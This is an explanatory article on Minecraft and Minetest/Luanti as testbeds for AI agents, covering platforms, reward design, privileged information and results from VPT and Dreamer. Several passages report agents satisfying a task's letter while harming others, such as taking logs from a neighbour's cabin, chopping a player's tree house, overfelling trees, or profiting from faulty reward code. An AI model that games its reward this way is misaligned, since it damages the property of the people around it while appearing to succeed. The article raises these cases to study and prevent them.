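# Minecraft-style worlds as testbeds for AI agents, and what their results say about the real world

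## Background: why researchers put AI agents in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore, dig up and rebuild a three-dimensional world of blocks. The Swedish company Mojang Studios released it in 2011, and with more than 425 million copies sold it is the best-selling video game of all time. AI researchers have run experiments in it since 2016. They connect a program to the game, let it control a character, give it a task such as finding a diamond, and record what it does. Some want to know how capable the program is, and others want to know how it behaves when the task leaves most choices open, for instance whether it damages what other players have built. Showing that either kind of result holds outside the game requires separate evidence.

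### The game

Minecraft generates its landscape from a number, the *world seed*, and adds more as the player walks, so the map is effectively endless. Forests, deserts and oceans cover the surface, with caves and ores below. Nearly everything is made of cubes, each of a single material, which the player can break, carry and place somewhere else. Gravity does not act on most cubes, so if a player removes the lowest cube of a tree trunk, the rest of the tree stays in the air.

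In Survival mode, the usual setting for experiments on gathering and crafting, the character gets hungry and can die. A day and a night together last twenty minutes, and monsters appear in the dark, so players soon need shelter and tools. They make tools by combining materials according to fixed recipes. A pickaxe, according to the Minecraft Wiki, a reference site about the game, takes two sticks and three pieces of wood, stone, metal or diamond. The material matters, because a pickaxe that is too weak for an ore breaks it and leaves the player with nothing. This produces a chain:

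| Tool in hand | What the player can now collect | What the player can make from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wood | Planks, sticks, a wooden pickaxe |
| Wooden pickaxe | Stone | A stone pickaxe, a furnace |
| Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron (by smelting the ore in the furnace), an iron pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | Diamond | A diamond pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | Obsidian | A portal to the Nether, a hostile second dimension |

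Minecraft's *The Copper Age* update added copper tools, a tier between stone and iron that players can skip.

Players don't have to follow this progression. Killing a dragon in a third dimension, the End, makes the credits roll, but the player then returns to the same world and carries on. Many people prefer to build castles, keep animals or trade with the computer-controlled villagers. Players can share a world over a network. In ordinary Survival play, one player can break the blocks of another's house as easily as they can break rock, and any idea of theft has to come from the players or a particular server's rules.

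### An agent sent to fetch wood

An *agent* is a program that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a task, such as collecting ten logs in Minecraft. An agent collecting logs is an *embodied agent* because it acts through a body located in a space. Its character faces one way at a time and has to walk to the tree. The *environment* is the world the agent acts in, together with the software that passes it observations and carries out its actions. An *observation* might be a picture of the character's view with a tree at the left edge, and an *action* might be to turn left, step forward or strike the block ahead.

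Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey, put these ideas into mathematics. The state of the world at step t, written s_t, includes everything that is true in it, down to the ore underground and the cabin behind the hill. When the agent takes action a_t, the world moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). The agent never receives s_t itself. It receives an observation o_t, which is a partial view, and so it has to choose its next action on the basis of its *history*:

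h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

If the environment also gives rewards along the way, Li and colleagues include them in the history. The *policy*, written π(a_t | h_t), is the rule that assigns each possible action a probability given that history. In most agents, the policy is a trained neural network. The history matters even in a task this simple, because if the character turns to avoid a pond and the tree drops out of view, the agent can work out where to return only from its earlier observations.

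A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more of it. For example, EleutherAI, whose *Alignment MineTest* project studies AI safety in Minetest, a free game much like Minecraft, published a reward rule for wood. The rule gives the agent 1.0 each time it digs a block whose name contains the word "tree". It ignores the block's position, which the game also supplies, so the agent gets the same reward for digging a trunk in the forest as for digging the same kind of trunk out of the wall of somebody's cabin.

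The usual training objective can make this worse. Agents typically maximise the expected value of a discounted sum, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a forest is 100 steps away and a neighbour's log cabin is 20 steps away, then at the start the first log from the forest is worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and the first log from the cabin is worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If nothing else affects the reward, training pushes the agent to take logs from the cabin.

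An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and researchers have to decide what ends it. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) sent agents on walking tours through Minecraft copies of real places and gave them at most 500 steps and six hours. An episode succeeded when the agent had visited every stop in order and declared itself finished. It failed early if the character died, left the game or fell out of the map. The agents worked from an instruction in words, and a separate program they could not inspect checked their positions. A language-model agent can therefore take on a task without receiving a numerical reward.

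In the same version of the game, the same world seed gives the same starting map, with forests and ponds in the same places. Later events can still differ between runs, because the agent or anyone else in the world may act differently.

### What the game offers over a maze or an Atari game

Devlin, Balla and colleagues note in *Reinforcement learning in Minecraft* that games have served as test beds for AI since the early work on chess and Go. Most games have a built-in measure of success, such as reaching the exit of a maze or scoring points in an Atari game. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose Minecraft for *MineDojo* partly because it has no set reward or fixed storyline.

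Minecraft tasks can also be very long. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 22 milestones that lead from the first piece of wood to the portal into the End. If an agent cannot find iron, everything that needs iron is out of reach, however good its later plans are. Unlike a wrong turn in a maze, which only delays the agent, a missing item can make hours of further effort pointless.

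*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such chains lower agents' success rates. Its tasks had one to four linked steps, and the instructions left out the earlier ones, so an agent told to mine a certain block had to work out that it first needed a tool. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested though not the newest today, completed 78% of the single-step tasks and 24% of the chained ones. Accumulating errors explain part of the drop, since four independent steps at 78% each would all succeed about 36% of the time. But the measured rate was lower than that, even though many of the chains had only two or three steps. Working out the missing steps, or finding what they require, seems to be hard in itself.

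Because Minecraft has no fixed goal, researchers can set almost any task they can put into words. Fan and colleagues divided theirs into 1,581 "programmatic" tasks and 1,560 "creative" ones. A function can check each programmatic task by looking at the state of the world and returning 1 for success or 0 for failure. For fetching wood, it only has to count the logs in the character's inventory. No simple function can check creative tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, so a person or another system has to judge the result.

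Safety researchers use this openness to study how an agent can complete a task without doing what the user wanted. This happens more easily in Minecraft than in chess, where playing well is nearly all the user wants, because a request for wood leaves so much unstated, including whose wood to take. Players have described a language-model helper that responded to such a request by chopping down the player's own tree house. A function that counts logs would have recorded a success. Researchers can only see this problem in a world that contains things people care about but the task does not mention, and a shared Minecraft world has many of them.

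Minecraft also has practical advantages. Li and colleagues note that real-world experiments are expensive, sometimes dangerous, and impossible to repeat exactly. A self-driving car that learns on public roads may kill someone, and it never meets the same traffic twice. In Minecraft, researchers can reload a saved world and run the test again. Yi and colleagues ran each agent five times in each of ten starting worlds, from an identical snapshot each time, so that they could attribute a difference in results to the one setting they had changed. Fan and colleagues let the experimenter choose the terrain, the weather and the items in the character's bag. Checking can also be automatic. In the tours by Cao and colleagues, an agent had reached a stop when its character stood within 3.5 blocks of the right spot and on the right floor. For the wood task, a researcher could place a cabin beside the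 starting point in one copy of the world, leave it out of another, and compare what the agent does.

### From Project Malmo to language models

Microsoft first showed its Minecraft research tool in March 2016 as Project AIX and opened it to the public that July as Project Malmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft opens its Minecraft AI research tool to the public* (2016). In *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) wanted agents that could learn many different tasks, from navigation to collaboration, and thought the game was varied enough to require this. MineRL followed in 2019 with a large collection of recorded human play. In a contest under its name, agents had to obtain a single diamond; another contest, BASALT, had four tasks with no simple test of success. In 2022 Fan and colleagues added thousands of tasks and more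 than 730,000 YouTube videos for agents to learn from. Much of this earlier work trained agents by trial and error or on recordings of people playing. Many current agents are built around a general-purpose language model, which reads a description or a screenshot and writes commands or short programs for the character to carry out. These agents now do some tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tours set by Cao and colleagues, and the strongest of the six models that Yi and colleagues tested reached the diamond in 72% of runs in which it had to find the ore for itself.

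### Skill transfer and behaviour transfer

The phrase "sim-to-world generalisation" covers two questions that are easily confused. *Skill transfer* is whether an ability that the agent learned in one world carries over to another. *Behaviour transfer* is whether its conduct carries over, such as its respect for limits or for other people's property.

An agent's skill can transfer to the real world without its behaviour, and vice versa. Suppose the wood agent always took its ten logs from the forest in the game and never touched the cabin, and was then given a robot body and a saw and sent into a real garden. It might bring back no wood, because the saw jams or because it expects the trunk to come apart one cube at a time, but still leave the neighbour's woodpile and fence alone. In that case, only its behaviour has transferred. Or it might handle the saw perfectly but return with ten lengths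 of the neighbour's fence, because the fence was nearer than the trees. Then only its skill has transferred. A test that counts pieces of wood would fail the harmless robot and pass the one that cut up the fence.

Even within a single simulated world, an agent can also learn a skill without learning when to hold back. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which an agent on a small grid earned one point for each tree it felled. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to fell fewer when they became scarce. The agent first learned to fell trees quickly and kept going until hardly any remained, after which its reward stayed very low for a long time. It had met few sparse forests before its own felling produced one, so it was now *out of distribution*, in a situation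 unlike those it had trained on. Restraint earned more reward in the long run in that experiment, but the wood agent's reward never takes the cabin's owner into account, so more training on it would not bring the same correction.

The rules of Minecraft limit skill transfer. Ju and colleagues used a language model to sort 3,382 Minecraft tasks, and only 1,497 remained after it classed more than half as dependent on knowledge specific to the game. A pickaxe recipe, for example, is no use in a garden. Respect for property might transfer more easily, since a fence can belong to somebody in either place, but conduct also depends on what the agent takes the situation to be. Among friends in Minecraft, pulling down a fence may be a joke that the owner can repair in a minute, and a language model with knowledge of the game may treat it that way. Such an agent could be careless in the game and careful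 outside it, in which case its behaviour would also fail to transfer, though with a good result.

The two kinds of transfer are not fully independent. A robot that cannot cut through a fence will leave it standing whatever its policy would otherwise do, so leaving it standing is evidence of good conduct only if the robot has the skill to cut it. Missing skill can also make harmless conduct dangerous. In Minecraft, an agent can cut through the base of a tree beside another player without anything falling on them. A robot that did the same in a real garden could kill someone standing nearby.

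## How the game becomes a programmable environment

Mojang designed Minecraft for a person with a keyboard and a screen. To let a program play instead, researchers need code that starts a world, sends the program's key presses to the game and returns what a player would see. Most researchers give this code two commands, reset and step, known together as the *gym interface* after OpenAI Gym, the software library that popularised them. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, is now the standard library.

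### One cycle of reset and step

In pseudocode, an episode looks like this:

```
observation, info = env.reset(seed=7)
history = [observation]
ended = False
while not ended:
    action = agent(history)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    history += [action, observation]
    ended = terminated or truncated
```

The call to `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation, such as a meadow with a tree at the left edge. The number 7 seeds the environment's random choices, but it fixes the terrain only if the developers connected the seed to terrain generation. The agent then picks an action, and `step` carries it out and advances the game. `step` returns the next observation, the reward, two flags for the end of the episode, and extra information such as the time elapsed.

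The first flag, `terminated`, is true if something in the world ended the episode, such as the character's death. The second, `truncated`, is true if the episode reached its time limit. The original Gym library had a single flag for both, which can distort training. Suppose an agent collects one log every 50 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Future logs are worth about 0.02 / (1 − 0.99), or 2, but if the character dies, they are worth 0. Code that treats a time limit as a death trains the agent as though future logs were worth 0 at the last step, when they are still worth about 2.

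*Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2025) describes what happens during one call to `step` on its platform for Minecraft-like worlds. The game has a server, which stores the world and applies its rules, and a client, which draws what one player sees. The client receives the agent's action from Python and turns it into virtual key presses and mouse movements. The server updates the world and runs any script the researcher has attached, including the one that sets the reward. The client then sends the new image, the reward and the termination flag back to Python.

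Minecraft advances in *ticks*, twenty per second, and many environments allow one action per tick. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that a proficient player can need more than twenty minutes to craft a diamond tool, or 24,000 actions at that rate.

Some platforms use other commands. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (Goss, Steininger and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent send one line of plain text per tick, for instance to select an iron pickaxe. The reply states whether the command worked, what penalty it carried and whether the agent has reached its goal. Teleporting ten blocks carries ten times the penalty of walking one, so an agent can't reduce the penalty for distance by teleporting. In the tours that Cao and colleagues set, a language model types commands into a terminal, and one command can run a whole script of movements. If each command counts as a step, steps have no fixed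 length in game time, so their number can't be compared with step counts from set-ups where the length is fixed.

### Minecraft underneath, or an open engine

Malmo, Microsoft's research tool, is a mod, an add-on that changes the game. It runs in Minecraft 1.11.2, a version from 2016, and exchanges messages with a Python program over a network connection, according to *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)* in the documentation for MOSAIC, a platform that includes Malmo. MineRL, which began at Carnegie Mellon University, put a Python package on top of Malmo and added more than 60 million frames of recorded human play.

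MineDojo's simulator sits on top of MineRL. Fan and colleagues gave all its tasks the same format for observations and actions, so that one agent could attempt every task, and opened up the Nether and the End as well as the ordinary world. They define a programmatic task as a tuple of five parts:

T = (G, 𝒢, I, f_S, f_R)

Here G is the goal in English, 𝒢 is optional advice, and I is the starting state of the agent and the world. The function f_S checks for success and returns 1 or 0. The function f_R calculates a reward, but most of the tasks don't have one. Both functions can read the full state, including things the agent cannot see. A researcher who wanted to protect the neighbour's cabin could therefore write an f_S that returns 0 if any of its logs are missing.

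Each layer makes the environment harder to change. EleutherAI pointed out that Minecraft's source code is closed, so developers had to decompile the game to modify it, and that Malmo had gone half a decade without an update. Its alternative, Minetester, adds the gym interface to Minetest, whose source code anyone can read and edit. Minetest is now called Luanti, and Craftium runs on a modified version of it. Luanti is an engine for block games, and researchers write each game's rules in short scripts in the Lua language. The example worlds in *Craftium* include a cage of spiders and a dungeon generator, and each took fewer than 160 lines of code.

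| Stack | Game underneath | What a researcher can change |
|---|---|---|
| MineRL | Minecraft, through Malmo | Mainly which of the supplied tasks to run |
| MineDojo | Minecraft, through MineRL | Terrain, weather, starting items and other preset options |
| Minetester | Minetest | Rewards and physics, by script, and the engine itself |
| Craftium | Luanti | Rewards, endings, maps, creatures and the number of agents, by script, and the engine itself |

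The drawback of the open engine is that it isn't Minecraft. Recordings of people playing Minecraft show different graphics, and what a language model has read about Minecraft helps only where the Luanti game copies the original. When Malagón and colleagues put a language model into one such copy, they told it in the prompt that it was in Minecraft.

Researchers still use the older stacks. *WISE* (2026) tested its agent in MineDojo, and *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) used MineStudio, a newer simulator built on MineRL.

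### Making the game wait for the agent

In an ordinary networked game, the server keeps updating the world whether or not a player acts. An agent that answers in a few milliseconds loses little. Malagón and colleagues also tried LLaVA, an open language model that accepts images, and it made roughly 7,000 choices in an hour, or one every half second. At Minecraft's speed, ten ticks would pass during each choice, and a monster could attack while the model was still processing an image taken before the monster arrived.

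Craftium has an optional setting that makes the server wait for the client before each update. Minetester similarly synchronizes the two by sending extra messages between them. Without this synchronization, the same agent could get different results on a fast computer and a slow one.

The clock causes a related problem because Luanti ties the time of day to real time, with a full cycle every twenty minutes. An agent that takes half a second per choice would get about 2,300 actions per cycle, against 24,000 for an agent that acts twenty times a second. The slower agent would go through about ten times as many nights for the same number of actions, so a comparison would partly measure hardware speed. Malagón and colleagues avoided this in their open world by calculating the time of day from the number of steps taken.

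A game running in lockstep waits for the agent's next decision, but a branch falling towards a robot in a garden does not. A good score in lockstep therefore shows that the agent can choose well, but not whether it can choose in time. *WISE* kept some of the time pressure by limiting each step to 50 milliseconds, the length of one game tick.

### No screen, many copies

Minecraft draws its world in a window, but researchers usually train agents on servers without monitors. The common solution is Xvfb, a program that imitates a monitor in memory. Minetester can use it, and EleutherAI was also working on a version that needs no imitation monitor. According to Malagón and colleagues, Xvfb is one reason Minecraft-based stacks are slow. They also blame the programming language, Java, and the fact that researchers cannot remove the parts of the full game they don't need.

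They measured the difference on one machine, and included ViZDoom, an environment based on the 1993 shooting game Doom:

| Framework | Steps per second, one copy | Time for a million steps | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftium | 2,747 | 6 minutes | 660 MB |
| ViZDoom | 2,092 | 8 minutes | 84 MB |
| MineDojo | 72 | 3.9 hours | 1.7 GB |

These speeds are for random actions, so they leave out the time an agent needs to choose an action or learn from it. Craftium and MineDojo also ran different tasks, and both produced pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. Craftium ran about a third slower with pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, and about 30% slower in a world with caves, plants and varied terrain than in a flat one. These slowdowns are far too small to close the 38-to-1 gap in speed.

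Craftium passed 12,000 steps per second with sixteen copies running at once, one per processor core. At that combined rate, it runs the 24,000 actions of a twenty-minute diamond hunt in about two seconds. This speed makes a large difference to an agent that learns by trial and error over millions of steps, but almost none to a language model, because the model takes much longer to choose an action than the game takes to run it. A MineDojo step takes about 14 milliseconds, while LLaVA took about 500 milliseconds to choose an action.

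Restarting takes time too. A *hard reset* closes and reopens the game engine, which takes a lot of time if the character keeps dying early. Craftium therefore also allows a *soft reset*, in which the researcher's script restores the world while the engine keeps running. But if the script restores the character and not a tree that was cut down, the next episode starts in a different world.

An experiment that runs overnight also has to survive software crashes. MineStudio can recover when the simulator crashes during training. In PAL, a separate manager launches the game and the agent, loads each test and records every step. The whole run stops if nothing has progressed for five times the maximum length of a game. Cao and colleagues give each task its own copy of the game and its own working folder, so one agent's files cannot affect another's run.

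### Deciding what stays random

Even with the same world seed, the weather, the monsters and the agent's own choices can vary, so *WISE* tested exploration under two conditions. In the controlled condition, the researchers switched off monsters and terrain variation and stopped the game clock. In the other, they left monsters, weather and nightfall on. Within each condition, every agent started from the same spot on the same seed. To test task completion, the researchers ran each method for 100 episodes on one fixed map.

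Testing two agents on the same map rules out the map as the reason for a difference in their scores. But even 100 episodes on one map show only how an agent performs on that map, and an agent that trained there may simply have memorised where the water is. *Minecraft Diamond Env*, in which the learning algorithm DreamerV3 first reached diamonds without human examples, instead generates a new world for every episode. This prevents agents from memorising the map but makes results noisier, because some worlds have iron near the starting point and others don't.

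Success rates are noisy even with the 100 test episodes per task that Fan and colleagues recommend. If an agent succeeds in about half of them, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If two such agents each play in their own random worlds, their success rates would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Goss and colleagues generated 1,000 versions of a four-room maze with different passages and colours. They trained an agent on 618 of them and tested it on mazes drawn from the other 382, where it succeeded about 94% of the time. Testing every agent on the same set of unseen worlds would also remove much of the noise from comparisons between agents.

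### EleutherAI's wood-cutter

EleutherAI tried out Minetester by training an agent to break wood. The agent gets a reward of 1.0 for each "tree" block it digs up, the same rule as in the cabin example. A Lua script applies this rule with a small function that the game runs whenever a player digs up a block. Minetester then passes the reward to the Python program along with the next picture.

The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that tries actions and makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. PPO alone failed completely because the untrained agent received almost no rewards to learn from. Its erratic actions rarely broke a block, and almost never broke one that gave a reward.

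An agent acting at random is very unlikely to break a log. Suppose a log breaks after 20 consecutive steps of digging, and letting go of the button resets the progress, as it does in Minecraft. If the agent has an independent 50% chance of pressing the button at each step, it will hold the button for a given run of 20 steps with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. It would also have to be facing a tree throughout.

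EleutherAI made the task easier in two places. On the agent's side it used a *wrapper*, a layer of code between the agent and the environment that alters what passes through. The wrapper, called AlwaysDig, overwrites part of every action:

```
to step(action):
    set action.DIG to True
    pass the action on to the real environment
```

The team also reduced the other controls to a few camera movements and walking forward, left or right, and gave the agent a small extra reward for jumping. Minetest's scripts let them reward the agent for having a tree in view or standing near one, before it had cut any wood. With these changes, an agent trained with PPO learned to walk up to trees and cut them down.

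The help also changes what the experiment can show. An agent with the dig button locked on cannot choose to leave something alone. If it dug through the wall of a neighbour's cabin, the damage would be little evidence about its policy, because the policy didn't control digging. Researchers who want to use such an agent as evidence about restraint have to unlock the button first.

In Craftium's version of the task, the agent chooses whether to dig. The script also gives 1 point for each block dug with "tree" in its name, but Malagón and colleagues start the agent in a dense forest with a steel axe and reduce its controls to eight actions. The full set has 21 keys, which allow more than two million combinations, not counting mouse movements. After a million training steps, PPO earned more than 6 points in an episode of 2,000 steps. Malagón and colleagues report these points as trees, but the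 script printed in the paper rewards each block, so an agent could earn several points from a single trunk.

### When the reward code is wrong

Confusing blocks with trees is harmless if readers only want to know whether the agent learned anything, but other mistakes change what it learns. Craftium has one function that gives a reward for a single step and another that gives it on every step until other code changes the value. If a researcher used the second for wood, an agent that dug up one block at step 100 would collect a point on each of the remaining 1,900 steps. Training would then favour digging up one block quickly and give the agent no reason to look for a second. An observer might blame the algorithm for behaviour that the reward code caused.

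Competitors in a MineRL contest reported a problem of this kind. MineRL's *General Information* said that the organisers would judge agents in environments with *sparse* rewards, where an agent was supposed to be rewarded only the first time it obtained each item on the way to a diamond. A *dense* version gave a reward every time. One competitor suspected that the evaluation server was running the dense version. Another replied that the sparse version itself seemed to give repeated rewards, and that its rewards also appeared to be doubled. A MineRL developer answered that repeated rewards should not occur. The competitor then described an agent that could not craft but had scored 8 or 10 in some episodes, which should have been impossible because getting past the first items in the chain requires crafting.

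Competitors had observed these two faults but not fully diagnosed them. The faults would have had different effects. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged because it doubles each policy's expected total, but repeated rewards can reverse the ranking. An agent that spends the whole episode chopping wood could outscore one that has made a pickaxe and gone to look for stone, and training on the same faulty code would push agents towards chopping.

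The competitor exposed the fault with little effort by running an agent that could not legitimately earn a high score and checking whether it got one.

### Bedrock-RL and Safactory

Two recent systems try to make such experiments easier to repeat. Bedrock-RL replaces the Java game with Netherite, a simulator written in C and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. Plushcap's *Bedrock-RL*, a summary of a post on Hugging Face's blog, describes the system as deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and actions always lead to the same result. Researchers can change the world, the reward or the model in a settings file while the code that checks success stays fixed, and the system records the seeds used to generate its data. It can also start several attempts from one shared state, so if one succeeds and another fails, the difficulty of the world cannot explain the difference.

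Bedrock-RL can also generate training examples from scripted experts. The experts may use *privileged information*, facts about the game state that a player could not see, such as the position of buried ore. An agent that works from pictures could not tell why the expert dug there, so the system keeps this information out of the examples the agent learns to copy.

The evidence so far is slight. In an example described by Plushcap, a small model learned to select an iron pickaxe. After ten training steps it succeeded more often when it had three attempts, but the result for single attempts was statistically inconclusive. The developers present the exercise as a check that the system works. Netherite also has to match Minecraft's rules closely before a result in one is good evidence about the other.

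Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Safactory* (2026) is mainly concerned with scale. It points out that running 100 tasks five times each, at 20 minutes a run, takes about a week if the runs go one after another. The system starts a pool of environments in advance and assigns agents to whichever environments are free, and the paper's example command requests 500 at once. Its Minecraft Gym runs the real game through Xvfb in a ready-made software package. The agent sees only the first-person picture and receives a reward only if it completes the task.

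Safactory can also save a run at an important moment, return to it and try a different continuation. Suppose that when the wood agent stands between the forest and the cabin, it has a 1% chance of attacking the cabin. A hundred continuations from a save at that moment would have a 63% chance of showing the attack at least once. The save has to include the agent's history as well as the blocks, because the policy depends on both. The continuations measure how the agent behaves at that spot, but not how often it gets there.

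*Safactory* describes this saving mechanism mostly in terms of computer files and deleted data. Its experiments cover conversation, phones, desktop computers, household tasks and tool use, so they don't show whether the mechanism can save and restore a Minecraft world precisely enough for this purpose.

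## What agents see and control, and what they can now do

An agent sent to fetch wood may receive the same picture as a human player and have to press keys to reach the tree. Or it may receive a text list of nearby blocks and call a ready-made command that finds a tree, walks to it and chops it down. Both agents can come back with ten logs, but only the one working from pictures had to recognise a tree and steer towards it. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what information and controls the agent had.

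### Keys and pixels, or text and commands

The agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* played with the same screen, mouse and keyboard controls as a person, at 20 actions a second. With these controls, simple tasks took many actions. To craft something, the agent had to open a menu and drag items into the right slots with the mouse pointer. Collecting one log took 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent was already facing the tree, so an untrained agent pressing keys at random would almost never get one.

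Many language-model agents instead use Mineflayer, a free JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft characters. A Mineflayer program can read the character's position, health, inventory and surroundings as text, and can make it walk to a point, dig up a block or craft an item. Researchers often build larger commands on top of these, such as `mineBlock`, which finds a block of the requested type, plans a route to it and digs it up. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), language-model agents wrote short Mineflayer programs that ran for a median of 33.5 seconds, during which an agent using a mouse and keyboard would have made 670 separate choices.

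Some interfaces combine visual input with control through code. In Cao and colleagues' city tours, agents saw screenshots but could write scripts that turned the camera by a set angle or held a movement key down for two seconds. They could also open a map with the destinations marked. But the agents did not receive exact coordinates, and the researchers switched off automatic navigation, so the agents still had to find their own way through doors and up stairs.

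### Mining a block the agent has never seen

A Minecraft server sends each player's computer all the blocks in the surrounding area, including those underground, but the game draws only the surfaces in view. A Mineflayer program can search everything the server has sent. A call to `mineBlock(diamond_ore)` can therefore take the character straight to ore behind solid rock, even if the ore did not appear in the text or pictures given to the language model. The position of that ore is privileged information, since a human player could not see it.

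According to Yi and colleagues, such facts can reach an agent in three ways. The environment can put them in the observation, return them when the agent asks about the world, or use them inside a command while it runs. Researchers who want a fair test tend to restrict the observations, and sometimes the answers to questions. But Yi and colleagues checked the released code of five earlier systems with ready-made commands and found that none restricted what the commands could read.

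This matters because a command that picks the target is making part of the agent's decision. An agent that searches for itself has a policy π(a_t | h_t), which depends on its history. Once a command reads the full state of the world, s_t, the policy becomes π(a_t | h_t, s_t). Yi and colleagues call a system *evidence-closed* if facts for which it has no evidence cannot affect what it does. If two worlds, s and s′, have so far given the agent the same evidence, it must choose each action with the same probability in both:

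π(a_t | h_t, s_t) = π(a_t | h_t, s′_t)

They test this with pairs of worlds. In one pair, ore is sealed behind a wall at one of two sites, and the same script runs in both worlds. Nothing visible shows which site has the ore, so an evidence-closed interface has to behave identically in both. With Mineflayer's normal access, the script digs out the sealed ore.

*EviCraft* measures how much this access helps by running the same agents in the same worlds under two rules. Under the line-of-sight rule, commands can use only what the character has seen or learned through its own actions. Under the full-access rule, they can use every nearby block that the server has sent. Three mid-sized language models reached the diamond in 32% to 40% of runs under the line-of-sight rule, and in 76% to 94% under full access. The strongest model reached it in 72% of runs under the line-of-sight rule, less often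 than any of the weaker models with full access. A ranking that mixed the two rules could therefore place a weaker model above a stronger one because of its access.

The rules also differ in range and in how long the system remembers a block. To check that these differences were not the cause, Yi and colleagues dropped only the line-of-sight condition, and two of the models gained 93% and 96% of the full-access advantage. When they gave full access only to the commands and kept observations and questions restricted, the same two models still gained 70% and 98% of the advantage, though with wide margins of error. Commands could help by revealing where targets were. In 737 of one model's 851 calls to the tunnel-digging command, the command returned a target's coordinates before the character had broken any blocks.

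Commands that choose targets automatically are a serious problem for experiments on conduct. Suppose the nearest logs are in the wall of a neighbour's cabin on the far side of a hill. If an agent calls a command to mine logs, its character may cross the hill and take the wall apart, even though the language model received no sign that the cabin existed. The damage is evidence of how the command chooses targets, but hardly any evidence of whether the model respects property. A researcher testing restraint has to make sure that the agent could have seen the cabin and chosen a different tree.

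### Learning from recordings

VPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, started from the fact that the internet is full of Minecraft videos but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed. The researchers got around this in four steps:

1. They paid people to play, and recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this.
2. They trained an *inverse dynamics model* on the recordings. It estimates the action at each moment from the frames before and after it.
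3. They ran this model over about 70,000 hours of online video, which labelled every frame with an estimated action.
4. They trained a policy to predict the labelled action from only the frames up to that moment.

Labelling is much easier than playing. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, and the labelling model doesn't need to work out why. The policy has to predict the turn before it happens, which requires some idea of what the player is after. On recordings held back from training, the labelling model got 90.6% of key presses right. The policy then learned by minimising

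−Σ log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

which is small when the policy gives a high probability to the action the player seems to have taken.

Imitation alone produced a weak player, which made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, against 5.44 for the paid players. The researchers next trained it on videos of the first minutes of a game, and then by trial and error for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 20 years of game time. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal and time limit reached these milestones in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The time limit was tight for both, since a good player usually needs more than 20 minutes to make a diamond tool.

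Trial and error alone could not have done this, since an agent that started with random actions never learned to collect logs reliably. Trial and error could also erase skills learned by imitation. While practising chopping wood, the agent could lose a skill such as using a furnace long before it had any iron to smelt. The researchers prevented this by penalising the policy for drifting too far from the version trained only by imitation. Without the penalty, the agent got no further than crafting tables.

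VPT's agent played based on what it saw and could not take instructions, but STEVE-1, from 2023, could follow short written ones. STEVE-1 is weak by current standards, completing 8.4% of tasks on average in *MC-EvoBench* (2026), where an agent that did nothing completed 1.5%.

### Practising inside a learned copy of the game

DreamerV3 learned by playing and also built a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. Its successor, Dreamer 4, does not play the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap wanted to train agents this way with robots in mind, because a half-trained robot that learns by trial and error can break things or hurt someone.

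Training has three phases. First, the world model learns to generate the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions, using the 2,541 hours of recorded play in VPT's dataset. The researchers then extend the same network to predict what the player will do and whether the player has just completed one of 20 tasks. This gives them a source of rewards and a policy that imitates people. In the last phase, the policy practises inside the world model. Each imagined run begins from a moment in the recordings. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the world model generates the result, and the network estimates the reward.

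To decide which actions to reinforce, the training compares two numbers at each step of an imagined run:

A_t = R_t − v_t

Here R_t is the discounted reward from step t onwards, summed over the imagined run, plus an estimate of the reward after the run ends, and v_t is the network's prediction of that reward. Training makes an action more likely when A_t is positive, meaning the reward was higher than predicted, and less likely when A_t is negative. A penalty again keeps the policy close to human play.

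Dreamer 4's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of play) counts for about 5% of its full value. A diamond 24,000 steps away would count for practically nothing. In the tests, the researchers therefore prompted the agent with a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond. The result shows that the agent can carry out these tasks, but it doesn't test whether the agent can work out their order.

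Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The best VPT agent that, like Dreamer 4, had trained without playing mostly got no further than sticks, which it made in 53% of games, although it had learned from about 100 times as much video. VPT's final agent found diamonds in almost 20% of games, but it had practised in the real game for the equivalent of two decades.

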